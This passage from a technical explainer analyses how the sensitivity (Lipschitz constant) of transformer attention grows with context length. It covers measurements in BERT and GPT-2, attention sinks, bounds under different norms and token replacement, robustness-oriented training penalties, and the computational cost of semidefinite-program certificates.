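| Vuckovic and colleagues | scores from squared distance | 1-Wasserstein | unbounded | $\sqrt{\log n}$ |
| Castin and colleagues | dot-product, with or without mask | Frobenius | ball of radius $R$ | $\sqrt n$ |
| Castin and colleagues, mean-field | dot-product, no mask | 2-Wasserstein, and so Frobenius | ball of radius $R$ | none, but a factor $e^{2\kappa}$ |
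| Yudin and colleagues | dot-product | Frobenius | ball of radius $R$ | $\sqrt n$ |
| Yudin and colleagues, local | dot-product | Frobenius | small changes around one input | up to $n$, depending on the weights |
| *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* | Sinkhorn | Frobenius | normalized tokens | none |

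## Do trained models show this growth on real text?

On ordinary text, attention becomes more sensitive as the number of tokens $n$ rises, but usually more slowly than in the worst case. Castin and colleagues measured growth close to $n^{1/4}$ in BERT, although their theorems allow growth up to $\sqrt n$. They tested sequences of at most 100 tokens, and pretrained GPT-2 did not follow the pattern.

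### Jacobian norms on two text collections

Castin and colleagues cut text from *Alice in Wonderland* and AG_NEWS, a collection of news articles, into non-overlapping sequences, ten for every even length from 2 to 100 tokens. They ran each sequence through a model, recorded the vectors entering one attention layer, and computed the local Lipschitz constant of the whole 12-head layer at that input. They tested pretrained BERT, in its usual form and as a decoder with a causal mask, and GPT-2, pretrained and with random weights.

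For 100 tokens of 768 numbers each, the Jacobian $J$ has 76,800 rows and columns, and so about 5.9 billion entries. Power iteration estimates its norm without writing out the matrix. It starts with a random change to the input, multiplies it by $J$ and then by $J^\top$, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. The change turns towards the direction that the layer amplifies most, and the factor by which $J^\top J$ stretches it approaches $\|J\|^2$. If the iteration stops early, the result is too low, so these numbers are estimates and not certificates.

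Between 2 and 100 tokens, growth like $n^{1/4}$ raises the constant by a factor of 2.7, while growth like $\sqrt n$ would raise it by a factor of 7.1. The $n^{1/4}$ rate appeared in BERT with and without the mask, and also in GPT-2 with random weights, so the growth does not require training.

The exponent $\tfrac14$ may not hold for longer texts. In inequality (1), the part that comes from moving a query does not grow with $n$, while the rest can grow like $\sqrt n$. Such a sum can look like a smaller power of $n$ at short lengths. For example, $4+\sqrt n$ and the multiple of $n^{1/4}$ that equals it at $n=2$ differ by at most about 12% up to 100 tokens, which would be hard to see in scattered data. At a million tokens they differ by a factor of seven.

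### Inputs built to be sensitive

To test whether real layers can reach the worst-case rate, Castin and colleagues needed inputs with a large local constant. Gradient ascent got stuck far from the best inputs, so they used the construction from their lower bound, which is built from the eigenvalues of one head in the layer. In this construction, $n-1$ identical tokens attend mostly to a single different one, so moving that token moves $n-1$ outputs at once. On these inputs, the measured constant grew like $\sqrt n$ in every model shown.

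For the two versions of BERT, the radius $R$ was 15.5 and 21.5, close to the average length of the token vectors on real text, so the worst rate occurs at realistic vector lengths. The rest of the input is less realistic because no ordinary text consists of one vector and many copies of another. The construction also starts at the attention layer, so it does not show that any text would make the earlier layers produce such vectors.

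GPT-2 with random weights needed much longer vectors to show $\sqrt n$ growth. Castin and colleagues set $R=100$, compared with 27.7 on text, because smaller values gave slower growth, but they do not explain why.

### The exception of pretrained GPT-2

In pretrained GPT-2, the constant could grow faster than $\sqrt n$ on *Alice in Wonderland*. This is consistent with the theorem, which holds for a fixed radius $R$. Castin and colleagues found that the average length of the token vectors changed with the length of the text, even after LayerNorm. The main term of the upper bound is proportional to $R^2\sqrt n$, so vectors that are 20% longer raise it by 44% at the same $n$.

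LayerNorm permits such changes because its learned scale stretches some directions more than others. The scale also limits the length of LayerNorm's output vectors, so growth faster than $\sqrt n$ cannot continue indefinitely.

Castin and colleagues attribute the effect to GPT-2's learned positional encoding, which adds a trained vector for each position in the text. BERT also learns such vectors but did not show the effect, so this explanation is incomplete.

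### Beyond 100 tokens

A hundred tokens is less than a page of text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes Kimi K3, a language model with a context of one million tokens. Between 100 and a million tokens, $n^{1/4}$ grows tenfold and $\sqrt n$ a hundredfold, so the choice of exponent matters far more over that range than over the one Castin and colleagues tested.

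Later work by Yudin and colleagues goes somewhat further, but measures something different. They computed true Jacobian norms for a vision transformer at 196 tokens. For the vision part of Qwen3-VL-4B, which turned each image into 1,500 tokens, they computed only upper bounds because the true norm required too much computation. Their own bound was still the tightest of the three they compared at that length. Each experiment used a single length, so neither gives a growth rate.

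*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) varies prompt length from 16 to 512 tokens in Qwen and LLaMA-3 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. It measures how close together a model's last layer places different prompts. For the hardest pairs, the ratio of output distance to input distance tended to fall as prompts became longer. This ratio reflects the lower end of a model's sensitivity. A model can bring some pairs of inputs closer together while pushing others further apart, so the result does not show whether the largest ratio rises.

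### Changing the attention weights by training

The attention weights enter the local bound of Yudin and colleagues through $\|P\|$ and the norm of the softmax derivative, $\|M_i\|$, which is at most ½. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) tested the softmax on attention scores from trained language models and found that the ratio of output change to input change came very close to this limit, reaching 0.4999 in GPT-2 and 0.4995 in Qwen3-8B.

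Yudin and colleagues designed a training penalty, JaSMin, to lower $\|M_i\|$. It uses their upper limit on this norm, $g_1=p_1(1-p_1+p_2)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are a query's two largest weights. For each head, JaSMin takes the largest $g_1$ among all queries and adds its logarithm to the training loss. If $g_1$ is at most 0.09, for instance, the largest weight must be either below 0.1 or above 0.9. The penalty thus favors attention that is either spread out or concentrated on one token.

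A variant divides $g_1$ by the same expression for the $k$-th and $(k+1)$-th largest weights, which favors attention spread evenly over at least $k$ tokens. It can't be used directly in language models with a causal mask, because the first $k-1$ tokens have fewer than $k$ tokens to attend to and the penalty becomes infinite.

The researchers fine-tuned ViT-B, a vision transformer, on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They then attacked the images with PGD, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the model's error, and with AutoAttack, a stronger method. The table gives the percentage of images that the model classified correctly. Each fraction is the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Specformer is an older method that penalizes the norms of the query, key and value matrices.

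| Training | No attack | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 91.05 | 27.47 | 13.11 | 2.10 |
| Specformer | 90.06 | 28.08 | 12.61 | 3.05 |
| JaSMin, basic form | 88.83 | 32.58 | 18.90 | 3.62 |
| JaSMin, $k=10$ | 91.08 | 30.29 | 15.47 | 2.45 |

The basic form gave the larger gains against attacks but lowered ordinary accuracy by about two percentage points. With $k=10$ and a weaker penalty, the gains were smaller and ordinary accuracy did not fall. On Imagenette, a set of larger images, the variant with $k=70$ raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 6.86% to 11.95% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 98.00% to 96.37%. A stronger penalty did not always help. On CIFAR-10, a similar set with 10 classes, the variant with $k=30$ and a strong penalty did worse against PGD than no penalty.

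JaSMin also considerably lowered the Jacobian norm of the whole model on CIFAR-100, while Specformer barely changed the average norm. This is good evidence that the distribution of attention affects sensitivity. But the models still failed on more than 96% of the CIFAR-100 images under AutoAttack, and the experiments did not vary the number of tokens. The basic penalty also does not remove the cause of $\sqrt n$ growth, because $g_1$ is zero when all queries put their whole weight on the same token.

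### Attention sinks

Trained language models come close to this pattern. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head must assign weight even when no token is relevant, and that weight often goes to the first token. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), as cited by Rizwan and colleagues, reports that in a model with 15 billion parameters, the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average, and 83% in one layer.

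Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the heads that give the first token more than 80% of their attention on average. In LLaMA 3.1, these made up 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. Barbero and colleagues also trained small models with different context lengths. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128 tokens and much more common in models trained on longer texts.

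If the queries give one token an average share $s$ of their attention, then $\|P\|$ is at least $s\sqrt n$. A head that kept a sink with $s=0.8$ at 128,000 tokens would therefore have a $\|P\|$ of at least 286, close to the worst possible value of 358.

Yet it is hard to exploit this by editing the text. Under a causal mask the first token attends only to itself, so changes to later tokens don't alter its vector in any layer. Many models also begin every text with the same special token, so the sink's vector is fixed.

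Even replacing the first token has little effect in the middle layers. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested seven Llama and Qwen models, placing every token in each model's vocabulary at the start of a text. In each model, more than 98% of the tokens developed extremely large entries in their vectors. Normalization then made these vectors nearly identical.

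In a 7-billion-parameter model that Sun and colleagues trained, the largest entry was 3,818. RMSNorm rescales the vector containing it to length $\sqrt d$, which is 64 at the usual width for a model this size, 4,096. By a rough calculation, it therefore shrinks a small change to that vector by a factor of about 60 or more, before the learned scale is applied. A certificate that lets every normalized vector move freely must still cover large changes to the sink, even though edits to the text hardly produce them.

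A sink reduces sensitivity for the remaining tokens. If a sink takes 80% of every query's attention and the other weights keep their proportions, those weights and their part of $P$ shrink to a fifth of their size without the sink. Barbero and colleagues observed this kind of damping in Gemma 7B. They changed a single word, for example from "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. Removing the special first token made the change spread much more and also made the attention weights more even.

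They also found that the first token had the smallest value vector in one Gemma head, so the sink adds little to the output. A small value vector does not reduce the local Lipschitz constant, because that depends on how the value matrix acts on a change to the token, not on the token's current value.

### Attention that spreads out

Longer texts also tend to make attention less concentrated, because every additional token takes a share of it. Suppose all tokens have equal scores except one, which scores higher by some margin. With 100 tokens, a margin of 6.8 gives that token 90% of the attention. With a million tokens, the same margin gives it only 0.09%, and it would need a margin of 16 to keep 90%.

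If the scores stay bounded, every weight eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that the entropy of the weights then grows like $\log n$. The entropy is zero when one token has all the attention and $\log n$ when all tokens share it equally. *DashAttention* (2026) calls this growth in entropy dispersion. Without a mask, uniform attention keeps $\|P\|$ near 1, so complete dispersion would stop the growth of the Lipschitz constant.

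However, the scores that trained models can reach delay complete dispersion far beyond any practical context, so we can only learn how far attention spreads in practice by measuring it. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) measured entropy in long-context language models and found two kinds of heads. In some, entropy stayed near zero for every query, for example below $10^{-5}$, which means one token received at least 99.999% of the attention. In others, entropy varied from query to query. Heads therefore differ in how much they spread their attention, and a few concentrated heads can keep a layer sensitive while others spread theirs.

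Low entropy alone does not make a head sensitive. If every token attends only to the one before it, the entropy is zero, but no token receives attention from more than two queries, so $\|P\|$ is at most $\sqrt2$. The growth depends on whether the queries attend to the same token, which can be seen from the column sums of $P$ but not from the entropy.

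## Does the growth depend on how a change to the input is measured?

Yes, it does. The $\sqrt n$ law holds when the Frobenius norm measures both the input change and the output change. If the measure is the largest change to any single token, attention on tokens in a ball has a Lipschitz bound that does not depend on $n$. If an attacker replaces one token and only one output matters, the possible effect shrinks like $1/n$ in very long contexts, provided the attention scores stay bounded.

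### One change, several measures

In the earlier example, 10,000 tokens all put their whole attention weight on token 1, and the value matrix is the identity. If token 1 moves by a small distance $\delta$ and the weights stay fixed, every output moves by $\delta$. The table gives the size of this change before and after the layer. The last column gives the ratio when all tokens move by the same $\delta$, which also moves every output by $\delta$.

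| Measure | Input change | Output change | Ratio | Ratio if all tokens move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius | $\delta$ | $100\,\delta$ | 100 | 1 |
| Max-over-tokens | $\delta$ | $\delta$ | 1 | 1 |
| Frobenius for the input, one output position | $\delta$ | $\delta$ | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2-Wasserstein | $\delta/100$ | $\delta$ | 100 | 1 |
| 1-Wasserstein | $\delta/10{,}000$ | $\delta$ | 10,000 | 1 |

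The 1-Wasserstein distance gives the largest ratio because it averages over the tokens. Token 1 is one ten-thousandth of the input, so moving it hardly changes the input distribution, while the whole output distribution moves by $\delta$.

Most of these measures are mean $L^p$ norms, which average the $p$-th powers of the token changes and take the $p$-th root. In the example the ratio is $n^{1/p}$, which is $n$ for $p=1$, $\sqrt n$ for $p=2$ and 1 in the limit $p=\infty$, the max-over-tokens norm. *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (Large, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a layer that treats each token separately keeps the same bound in every mean $L^p$ norm. The choice of $p$ therefore affects the bound for attention, which mixes tokens, but not for the perceptron layers between attention layers.

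A ratio of $n$ is consistent with the 1-Wasserstein bound of Vuckovic and colleagues, even though that bound does not depend on $n$. The bound contains the factor $e^{2\kappa}$, where $\kappa=\|A\|R^2$ is the limit on the scores, so the ratio can grow in proportion to $n$ until $n$ is about $e^{2\kappa}$.

Wasserstein distances also ignore the order of the tokens, which makes them unsuitable for causal attention. The sequences $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are the same distribution, so the distance between them is zero. A masked head whose query, key and value matrices all equal 1 turns them into $(-1,\,0.762)$ and $(1,\,-0.762)$. These are different distributions, so the head has no finite Lipschitz constant under this distance. Castin and colleagues therefore attach a position to every token and let mass move only between tokens at the same position. Under their rule, two sequences of different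 lengths are infinitely far apart, so the masked bound does not limit the effect of inserting or deleting words.

### Why the softmax adds no factor of $n$

A longer context gives the softmax more scores to process, but this does not make it more sensitive. For any two score vectors $s$ and $s'$, Ataei proves

$$\|\sigma(s)-\sigma(s')\|_1\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\mathrm{range}(s-s')\;\le\;\max_j|s_j-s'_j| ,$$

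where $\sigma$ is the softmax, $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values, and the range is the largest entry minus the smallest. The range is the natural measure here because adding the same number to all scores leaves the weights as they were.

The proof starts with a very small change $u$ of the scores. Weight $a_k$ then changes by $a_k(u_k-\bar u)$, where $\bar u=\sum_k a_ku_k$ is the average of $u$ under the current weights. The total change is the mean absolute deviation of $u$ from its average:

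$$\sum_k a_k|u_k-\bar u| .$$

The deviations above the average balance those below it, so the sum is twice either part. Let $p$ be the total weight of the entries above the average, $\alpha$ the distance from the average up to the largest entry, and $\beta$ the distance down to the smallest. The sum is then at most $2p\alpha$ and also at most $2(1-p)\beta$. The smaller of these two limits is largest when they are equal, which gives

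$$\frac{2\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}\;\le\;\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{range}(u).$$

Adding up such small steps along the straight line from $s'$ to $s$ proves the bound for changes of any size.

Suppose a million keys have equal scores and half of the scores rise by 0.2. The combined weight of that half rises from 0.5 to 0.5498, and the absolute changes in all the weights sum to 0.0997, just under the limit of 0.1. With only two keys, raising one score by 0.2 gives the same combined weight and the same total change.

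*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* proves a Lipschitz constant of ½ for softmax in every $\ell_p$ norm, with the same norm used for scores and weights. The absolute values in column $j$ of the softmax's Jacobian add up to $2a_j(1-a_j)$, which is at most ½. The matrix is symmetric, so the same holds for its rows. The column sums give the bound for $p=1$, the row sums give it for $p=\infty$, and an interpolation inequality extends it to every $p$ in between. The constant cannot be lowered for any $p$.

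For attention, Ataei's combination of norms is more useful than the Euclidean case $p=2$. Converting from the largest score change to the Euclidean norm multiplies the bound by $\sqrt n$, and converting from the Euclidean norm to the sum of absolute weight changes multiplies it by $\sqrt n$ again, so the final constant would be $n/2$ instead of 1.

### A bound for the largest change to any token

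The softmax bound leads quickly to a length-free bound for a standard head on tokens in a ball of radius $R$. Let every token move by at most a small $\delta$. A score depends on one query and one key, and each of them can shift it by $\|A\|R\delta$. By Ataei's inequality, the weights of one query then change by at most $2\|A\|R\delta$ in total. The values have length at most $\|V\|R$, so the new weights move the output by at most $2\kappa\|V\|\delta$. The movement of the values themselves adds at most $\|V\|\delta$. In the max-over-tokens norm this gives

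$$\mathrm{Lip}_{\max}\;\le\;\|V\|\,(1+2\kappa), \tag{2}$$

with or without a causal mask. For $\|V\|=1$ and $\kappa=100$ the bound is 201 at every length. The Frobenius bound from inequality (1) is about 101,100 at a million tokens.

A bound that doesn't depend on $n$ can still be too large to be useful. Any two outputs of the head differ by at most $2\|V\|R$, so with $\kappa=100$ inequality (2) is informative only for token changes below about 1% of $R$. Ataei's results for GPT-2 small suggest that changes of this size matter. When every token could move by 1% of its length, the median head had at least one attention weight whose certified upper limit was about 14 times its lower limit.

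Large and colleagues had earlier proved a bound in this norm for a modified head, which divides the scores by $d_k$ instead of $\sqrt{d_k}$. They measure a vector by its root-mean-square (RMS) size, its length divided by the square root of its dimension. If no query, key or value has an RMS size above 1, their attention function has Lipschitz constant at most 1. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, extend the result to vectors of any bounded size. Their bound is the length-free formula mentioned earlier,

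$$\max\big(1,\;\|v\|\max(\|q\|,\|k\|)\big),$$

where $\|q\|$, $\|k\|$ and $\|v\|$ are the largest RMS sizes among the queries, keys and values.

The proof uses the product rule to split the change in an output into a part from the values and a part from the attention weights. With the weights fixed, an output is an average of values, so it moves by at most $\|\Delta v\|$. For the second part, a dot product divided by $d_k$ is at most the product of the two vectors' RMS sizes, so no score changes by more than $\|\Delta q\|\|k\|+\|q\|\|\Delta k\|$. The softmax does not amplify this change, and the values multiply it by at most $\|v\|$. Adding the two parts gives the bound for an input change of size $\|\Delta q\|+\|\Delta k\|+\|\Delta v\|$.

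If the query, key and value matrices each have norm 1, a token change of size $\delta$ can change all three vectors by $\delta$, so the sum of their changes can be $3\delta$. Both groups therefore multiply the attention output by one third to obtain a layer with Lipschitz constant 1.

Newhouse and colleagues motivate the division by $d_k$ with a remark in the original transformer paper. Dot products of random vectors are typically about $\sqrt{d_k}$ in size, which explains the usual division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. But trained queries and keys can align, and two perfectly aligned vectors of RMS size 1 have a dot product of $d_k$. Large and colleagues add that the usual scaling allows no bound like theirs. It rules out a bound independent of the width $d_k$, but not one independent of the length $n$.

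Suppose two tokens have opposite keys and opposite values, and the query is perpendicular to both keys, with every vector having RMS size 1. If the query moves by $\delta$ towards one key, the usual scores change by $\pm\sqrt{d_k}\,\delta$, and the output moves by $\sqrt{d_k}\,\delta$. With $d_k=64$, as in GPT-2 small, the output moves 8 times as far as the query. Adding tokens cannot raise this ratio, because the softmax bound does not depend on the number of tokens.

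### Where the factor returns

The Frobenius norm of a change to $n$ tokens is at least its max-over-tokens norm and at most $\sqrt n$ times as large. It follows that

$$\mathrm{Lip}_F\le\sqrt n\,\mathrm{Lip}_{\max}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{Lip}_{\max}\le\sqrt n\,\mathrm{Lip}_F .$$

Applying the first conversion to inequality (2) gives $\|V\|\sqrt n\,(1+2\kappa)$, which is the Frobenius bound of Yudin and colleagues for the whole ball. This conversion loses little, since the Frobenius constant can grow like $\sqrt n$. The second conversion is loose because it turns a Frobenius bound of order $\sqrt n$ into a max-over-tokens bound of order $n$, although the true max-over-tokens constant does not grow with $n$.

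Proofs can also pick up powers of $n$ along the way. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* applies its result to scaled cosine similarity attention, which rescales queries and keys to unit length before comparing them. The sharper softmax constant removes a factor of 2 from an older bound, but the main term still grows like $n^2$. If a small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the rescaling smooth and the layer rescales its values too, the argument behind inequality (2) gives

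$$\mathrm{Lip}_F\;\le\;\sqrt n\;\frac{\nu}{\sqrt\epsilon}\,\Big(\tau\|W^Q\|+\tau\|W^K\|+\|W^V\|\Big),$$

where $\tau$ multiplies the scores, $\nu$ multiplies the output, and the three matrices produce the queries, keys and values. At 1,000 tokens, $n^2$ is a million and $\sqrt n$ is about 32.

The order of the steps matters even more in a deep network. A simple certificate multiplies the bounds of the layers. For 12 attention layers and 10,000 tokens, a product of Frobenius bounds contains the factor $(\sqrt n)^{12}=10^{24}$. If the proof uses the max-over-tokens norm through all layers and converts to the Frobenius norm once at the end, the factor is $\sqrt n=100$. Newhouse and colleagues multiply their layer bounds in the max-over-tokens norm, so their bounds for whole transformers do not contain $n$ either. The other constants still multiply across layers. With $\kappa=100$ and $\|V\|=1$,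 inequality (2) alone contributes $201^{12}$, or about $4\times10^{27}$.

### Replacing a few tokens

These norms are a poor measure of an attacker's edits to a text. Replacing one word can move its vector from one side of the ball to the other, a distance of $2R$. In the max-over-tokens norm, this is the largest possible change, so replacing one token can count as much as replacing all of them. Counting the replaced tokens makes more sense.

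If an attacker replaces $k$ tokens other than a given query, the weighted average value $\bar y$ of the remaining tokens stays the same, because neither they nor the query have changed. The output for that query is a mixture of $\bar y$ and the average value of the replaced tokens. If the replaced tokens can never receive more than a share $\omega$ of the attention, the output stays in a ball of radius $\omega\|V\|R$, so it can move by at most $2\omega\|V\|R$.

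How large can $\omega$ be? Ataei gives the exact maximum of one attention weight when every score has known limits: the token's own score takes its upper limit and all other scores take their lower limits. If all scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, the same calculation for $k$ tokens gives

$$\text{output change}\;\le\;2\|V\|R\;\frac{k}{k+(n-k)\,e^{-2B}} . \tag{3}$$

For $B=1$ and one replaced token, the limit is 1.5% of $\|V\|R$ at 1,000 tokens and 0.0015% at a million. Once $n$ is much larger than $e^{2B}$, the limit falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$. If an attacker controls a fixed fraction of the tokens instead, the limit does not shrink as the text grows. For $B=1$ and 1% of the tokens, it is about 14% of $\|V\|R$.

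Vuckovic and colleagues derive the same rate in a different way. They compare a query's outputs when it attends to two different sets of tokens, such as two samples of a node's neighbours in a graph. The outputs differ by at most a constant times the 1-Wasserstein distance between the sets. If two sets of $n$ tokens differ in only one token, the 1-Wasserstein distance is the distance between the old and new tokens divided by $n$.

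The $1/n$ law has conditions that matter in practice.

- **The scores must be small compared with $\log n$.** Pretrained GPT-2 and BERT permit scores so large that the limit starts to fall only far beyond any practical context length.
- **The attacker must not replace the query.** Let half of the tokens be at $R$ and half at $-R$, with scores of $\pm1$. If the token that asks the query switches from $R$ to $-R$, its output goes from about $0.76R$ to about $-0.76R$, however long the text is.
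- **Under a causal mask, only the tokens that a query can see count.** For the 20th token, $n$ in inequality (3) is 20, even in a text of a million tokens.

With several layers, the rate survives if the scores stay bounded and the layers between are Lipschitz, though the constants multiply. A causal mask adds a logarithm. Suppose two layers attend evenly to all visible tokens and the first token moves by $\delta$. After the first layer, output $i$ has moved by $\delta/i$. The last output of the second layer averages these movements and moves by

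$$\frac{\delta}{n}\Big(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n\Big).$$

At 10,000 tokens this is about $0.001\,\delta$, ten times the movement of the last output after one layer.

### Scores that grow with $\log n$

The dilution that limits an attacker also makes it hard for a head to retrieve one relevant token from a long text. A simple remedy is to multiply all scores by $c\log n$ for some constant $c$. If the original scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, the largest possible weight of one token becomes

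$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,n^{-2Bc}} .$$

For $2Bc<1$ the largest weight still tends to zero, but more slowly than $1/n$. At $2Bc=1$ it stays near one half, and above that it approaches 1. With a million tokens and $B=1$, it is 0.0007% without scaling, 0.1% for $c=\tfrac14$, 50% for $c=\tfrac12$ and 99.9999% for $c=1$. Scaling that lets a head attend mostly to one token among a million also lets one planted token dominate its output.

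The scaling also changes the other bounds. For a fixed head, the Frobenius lower bound of Castin and colleagues eventually falls as $n$ grows, but with scaled scores and $2cR^2\gamma\ge1$, it stays at or above $\tfrac12\sqrt{n-1}$ for every $n$, so the growth never levels off. The bound in inequality (2) becomes $\|V\|(1+2c\kappa\log n)$. For $\|V\|=\kappa=c=1$, this is 28.6 at a million tokens, compared with 3 without scaling.

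### Which measure fits which claim?

A safety claim should specify what an attacker may change and which outputs matter. The table lists bounds for one attention head whose tokens lie in a ball, where $\delta$ is the size of a small change to the input, measured as stated.

| Claim to prove | Measure of the input change | Output | Bound | Growth with $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight noise on every token barely affects one answer | largest change to a token | one position | $\lVert V\rVert(1+2\kappa)\,\delta$ | none |
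| A fixed total change barely affects one answer | Frobenius | one position | $\lVert V\rVert(1+2\kappa)\,\delta$ | none |
| A fixed total change barely affects all outputs together | Frobenius | all, Frobenius | $\lVert V\rVert\big((1+\kappa)\sqrt n+\kappa\big)\delta$ | up to $\sqrt n$ |
| A few replaced tokens barely affect one answer | number of tokens $k$ | one position | inequality (3) | falls like $1/n$ if scores are bounded and $n$ is large |

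The first row suits rounding errors, or noise spread over all patches of an image. A language model predicts the next token from its last position, so a claim about that prediction needs a bound on only one output of the final layer. The earlier layers still need a bound for every position, which the max-over-tokens norm provides without a factor of $n$. The Frobenius norm for all outputs suits a system that uses the whole output sequence, when the total error matters.

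Ataei's certificates for continuous changes resemble the first row, with a separate set of allowed values for each token. On GPT-2 small, letting the attacker also change the query token increased the possible swing in the logarithm of an attention weight by a median factor of about 2.4.

For word substitutions, a list of allowed replacements describes the attacker's options better than a ball does. A ball that contains the vectors of all synonyms of a word also contains many vectors that belong to no word, and a certificate must cover those too. Ataei shows how to compute the exact worst case of a head efficiently when each token has its own list, even though the number of possible texts is the product of the list lengths.

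## How large does the semidefinite program become as tokens are added?

For one attention head of GPT-2 small, read at one position, Ataei's semidefinite program contains a matrix with $1+193n$ rows, where $n$ is the number of keys the head attends to. The number of matrix entries grows like $n^2$, and the solve time grew roughly like $n^3$ between 5 and 13 keys. At GPT-2's full context of 1,024 tokens, a single copy of the matrix would take up 156 gigabytes. A program that covers all $n$ outputs together has on the order of $n^4$ entries.

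### LipSDP grows with neurons, not with tokens

Fazlyab and colleagues designed LipSDP for feed-forward networks, which have no attention. Consider a network with one layer of $N$ neurons, $f(x)=W_1\,\phi(W_0x+b_0)+b_1$, where $\phi$ applies the same activation function to every neuron and the slope of this function lies between 0 and 1. If the input changes by $u$, the input of neuron $i$ changes by $w_i\cdot u$, where $w_i$ is row $i$ of $W_0$. The neuron's output then changes by some amount $p_i$ with

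$$p_i\,(w_i\cdot u-p_i)\ge0 .$$

This is the constraint from the single-neuron example, now once for every neuron. With a multiplier $\lambda_i$ for each constraint, the same steps as before lead to the LMI

$$\begin{pmatrix}L^2I&-W_0^\top T\\-TW_0&2T-W_1^\top W_1\end{pmatrix}\succeq0,$$

where $T$ is the diagonal matrix of the $\lambda_i$. The matrix has one row for each input coordinate and one for each neuron, but the program has only $N+1$ unknowns, namely $L^2$ and the multipliers.

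The LipSDP version with a multiplier for every pair of neurons assumes that the slope limit holds for differences between neurons too:

$$(p_1-p_2)\big((v_1-v_2)-(p_1-p_2)\big)\ge0,$$

where $v_i$ is the change in the input of neuron $i$. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed that this inequality is false. Take two ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. Let the input of the first rise from $-1.5$ to 0 and that of the second from 0 to 1. Then $v=(1.5,\,1)$ and $p=(0,\,1)$, and the left side is $-1.5$.

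The error can produce a false certificate. Pauli and colleagues give the network $\tanh(x+1)-\tanh(x-1)-0.5$, which closely follows the cosine between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$ and reaches a slope of about 0.9. Both neurons receive the same change in input, so $v_1-v_2=0$ and the false inequality forces $p_1=p_2$. The output depends only on the difference between the two neurons, so the program wrongly certifies that the output hardly changes. The version with one multiplier per neuron remains valid, and *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) describes that version's constraints as the standard ones in later work.

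For that version, Fazlyab and colleagues report 5 seconds for a layer of 500 neurons, 28 seconds for 1,000 and 735 seconds for 3,000. Doubling the layer from 1,500 to 3,000 neurons multiplied the time by nine, slightly more than the factor of eight that cubic growth would give. They also bounded a network of 50,000 neurons, in 500 layers of 100, in about 12 minutes by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying the pieces' bounds, which usually gives a looser result.

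Later methods make better use of the network's layered structure. Each layer connects only to its neighbours, so most blocks of the large matrix are zero. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, used this to replace the large matrix condition with an equivalent set of smaller ones. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still found severe scaling problems for deep and wide networks. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, study networks that control a physical system. The size of the matrices in their final stability test depends only on the widths of the last two layers, not on the depth.

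None of these computing requirements depends on the context length. A transformer's perceptron layers apply the same weights to each token separately, so a bound for one token also holds for the whole sequence, and the program needs to be solved only once for all context lengths. GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden neurons in each perceptron, about as many as the largest single layer that Fazlyab and colleagues timed.

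### The moment matrix of one attention head

Tokens interact in an attention layer, so a single program must include all of them. Ataei considers one head at one query position, with $n$ keys, one of which belongs to the query token. Each token is $x_j=\bar x_j+u_j$, where $\bar x_j$ is its original vector and $u_j$ is a change of length at most $\rho_j$. The aim is to bound the output along a fixed direction $c$, with the changes $u_1,\dots,u_n$ and the attention weights $a_1,\dots,a_n$ as unknowns.

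Two kinds of products make the problem hard. In the notation used above, the score of key $j$ is

$$s_j=\bar x_i^\top A^\top\bar x_j+u_i^\top A^\top\bar x_j+\bar x_i^\top A^\top u_j+u_i^\top A^\top u_j ,$$

and its last term multiplies the change in the query token $i$ by the change in the key token $j$. The output along $c$ is $\sum_j a_j\,c^\top V(\bar x_j+u_j)$, which multiplies weights by changes. The moment matrix provides a variable for each of these products:

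$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&u^\top&a^\top\\u&Y_{uu}&Y_{ua}\\a&Y_{au}&Y_{aa}\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

Here $u$ collects all the changes, $a$ collects all the weights, and the blocks $Y$ stand for their products. The scores and the output are then linear in the entries of $X$.

The softmax needs separate treatment. Let $\tau=\log\sum_l e^{s_l}$ and $t_j=s_j-\tau$, so that $a_j=e^{t_j}$. The points on this curve do not form a convex set, but the region between the curve and a chord above it does. The lower limit, $a_j\ge e^{t_j}$, is an exponential cone constraint, which modern solvers can handle directly. The upper limit is the chord over an interval guaranteed to contain $t_j$. For example, if a weight lies between 0.10 and 0.12, then at the midpoint of the interval for $t_j$ the true weight is 0.1095 and the chord allows up to 0.1100.

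The intervals come from a preliminary step that bounds each score with a small SDP over a 129 × 129 matrix. Further constraints limit the length of each $u_j$, make the weights sum to one, and relate the product variables to the quantities they represent. For example, because the weights sum to one, the products of $u_k$ with all $n$ weights must add up to $u_k$.

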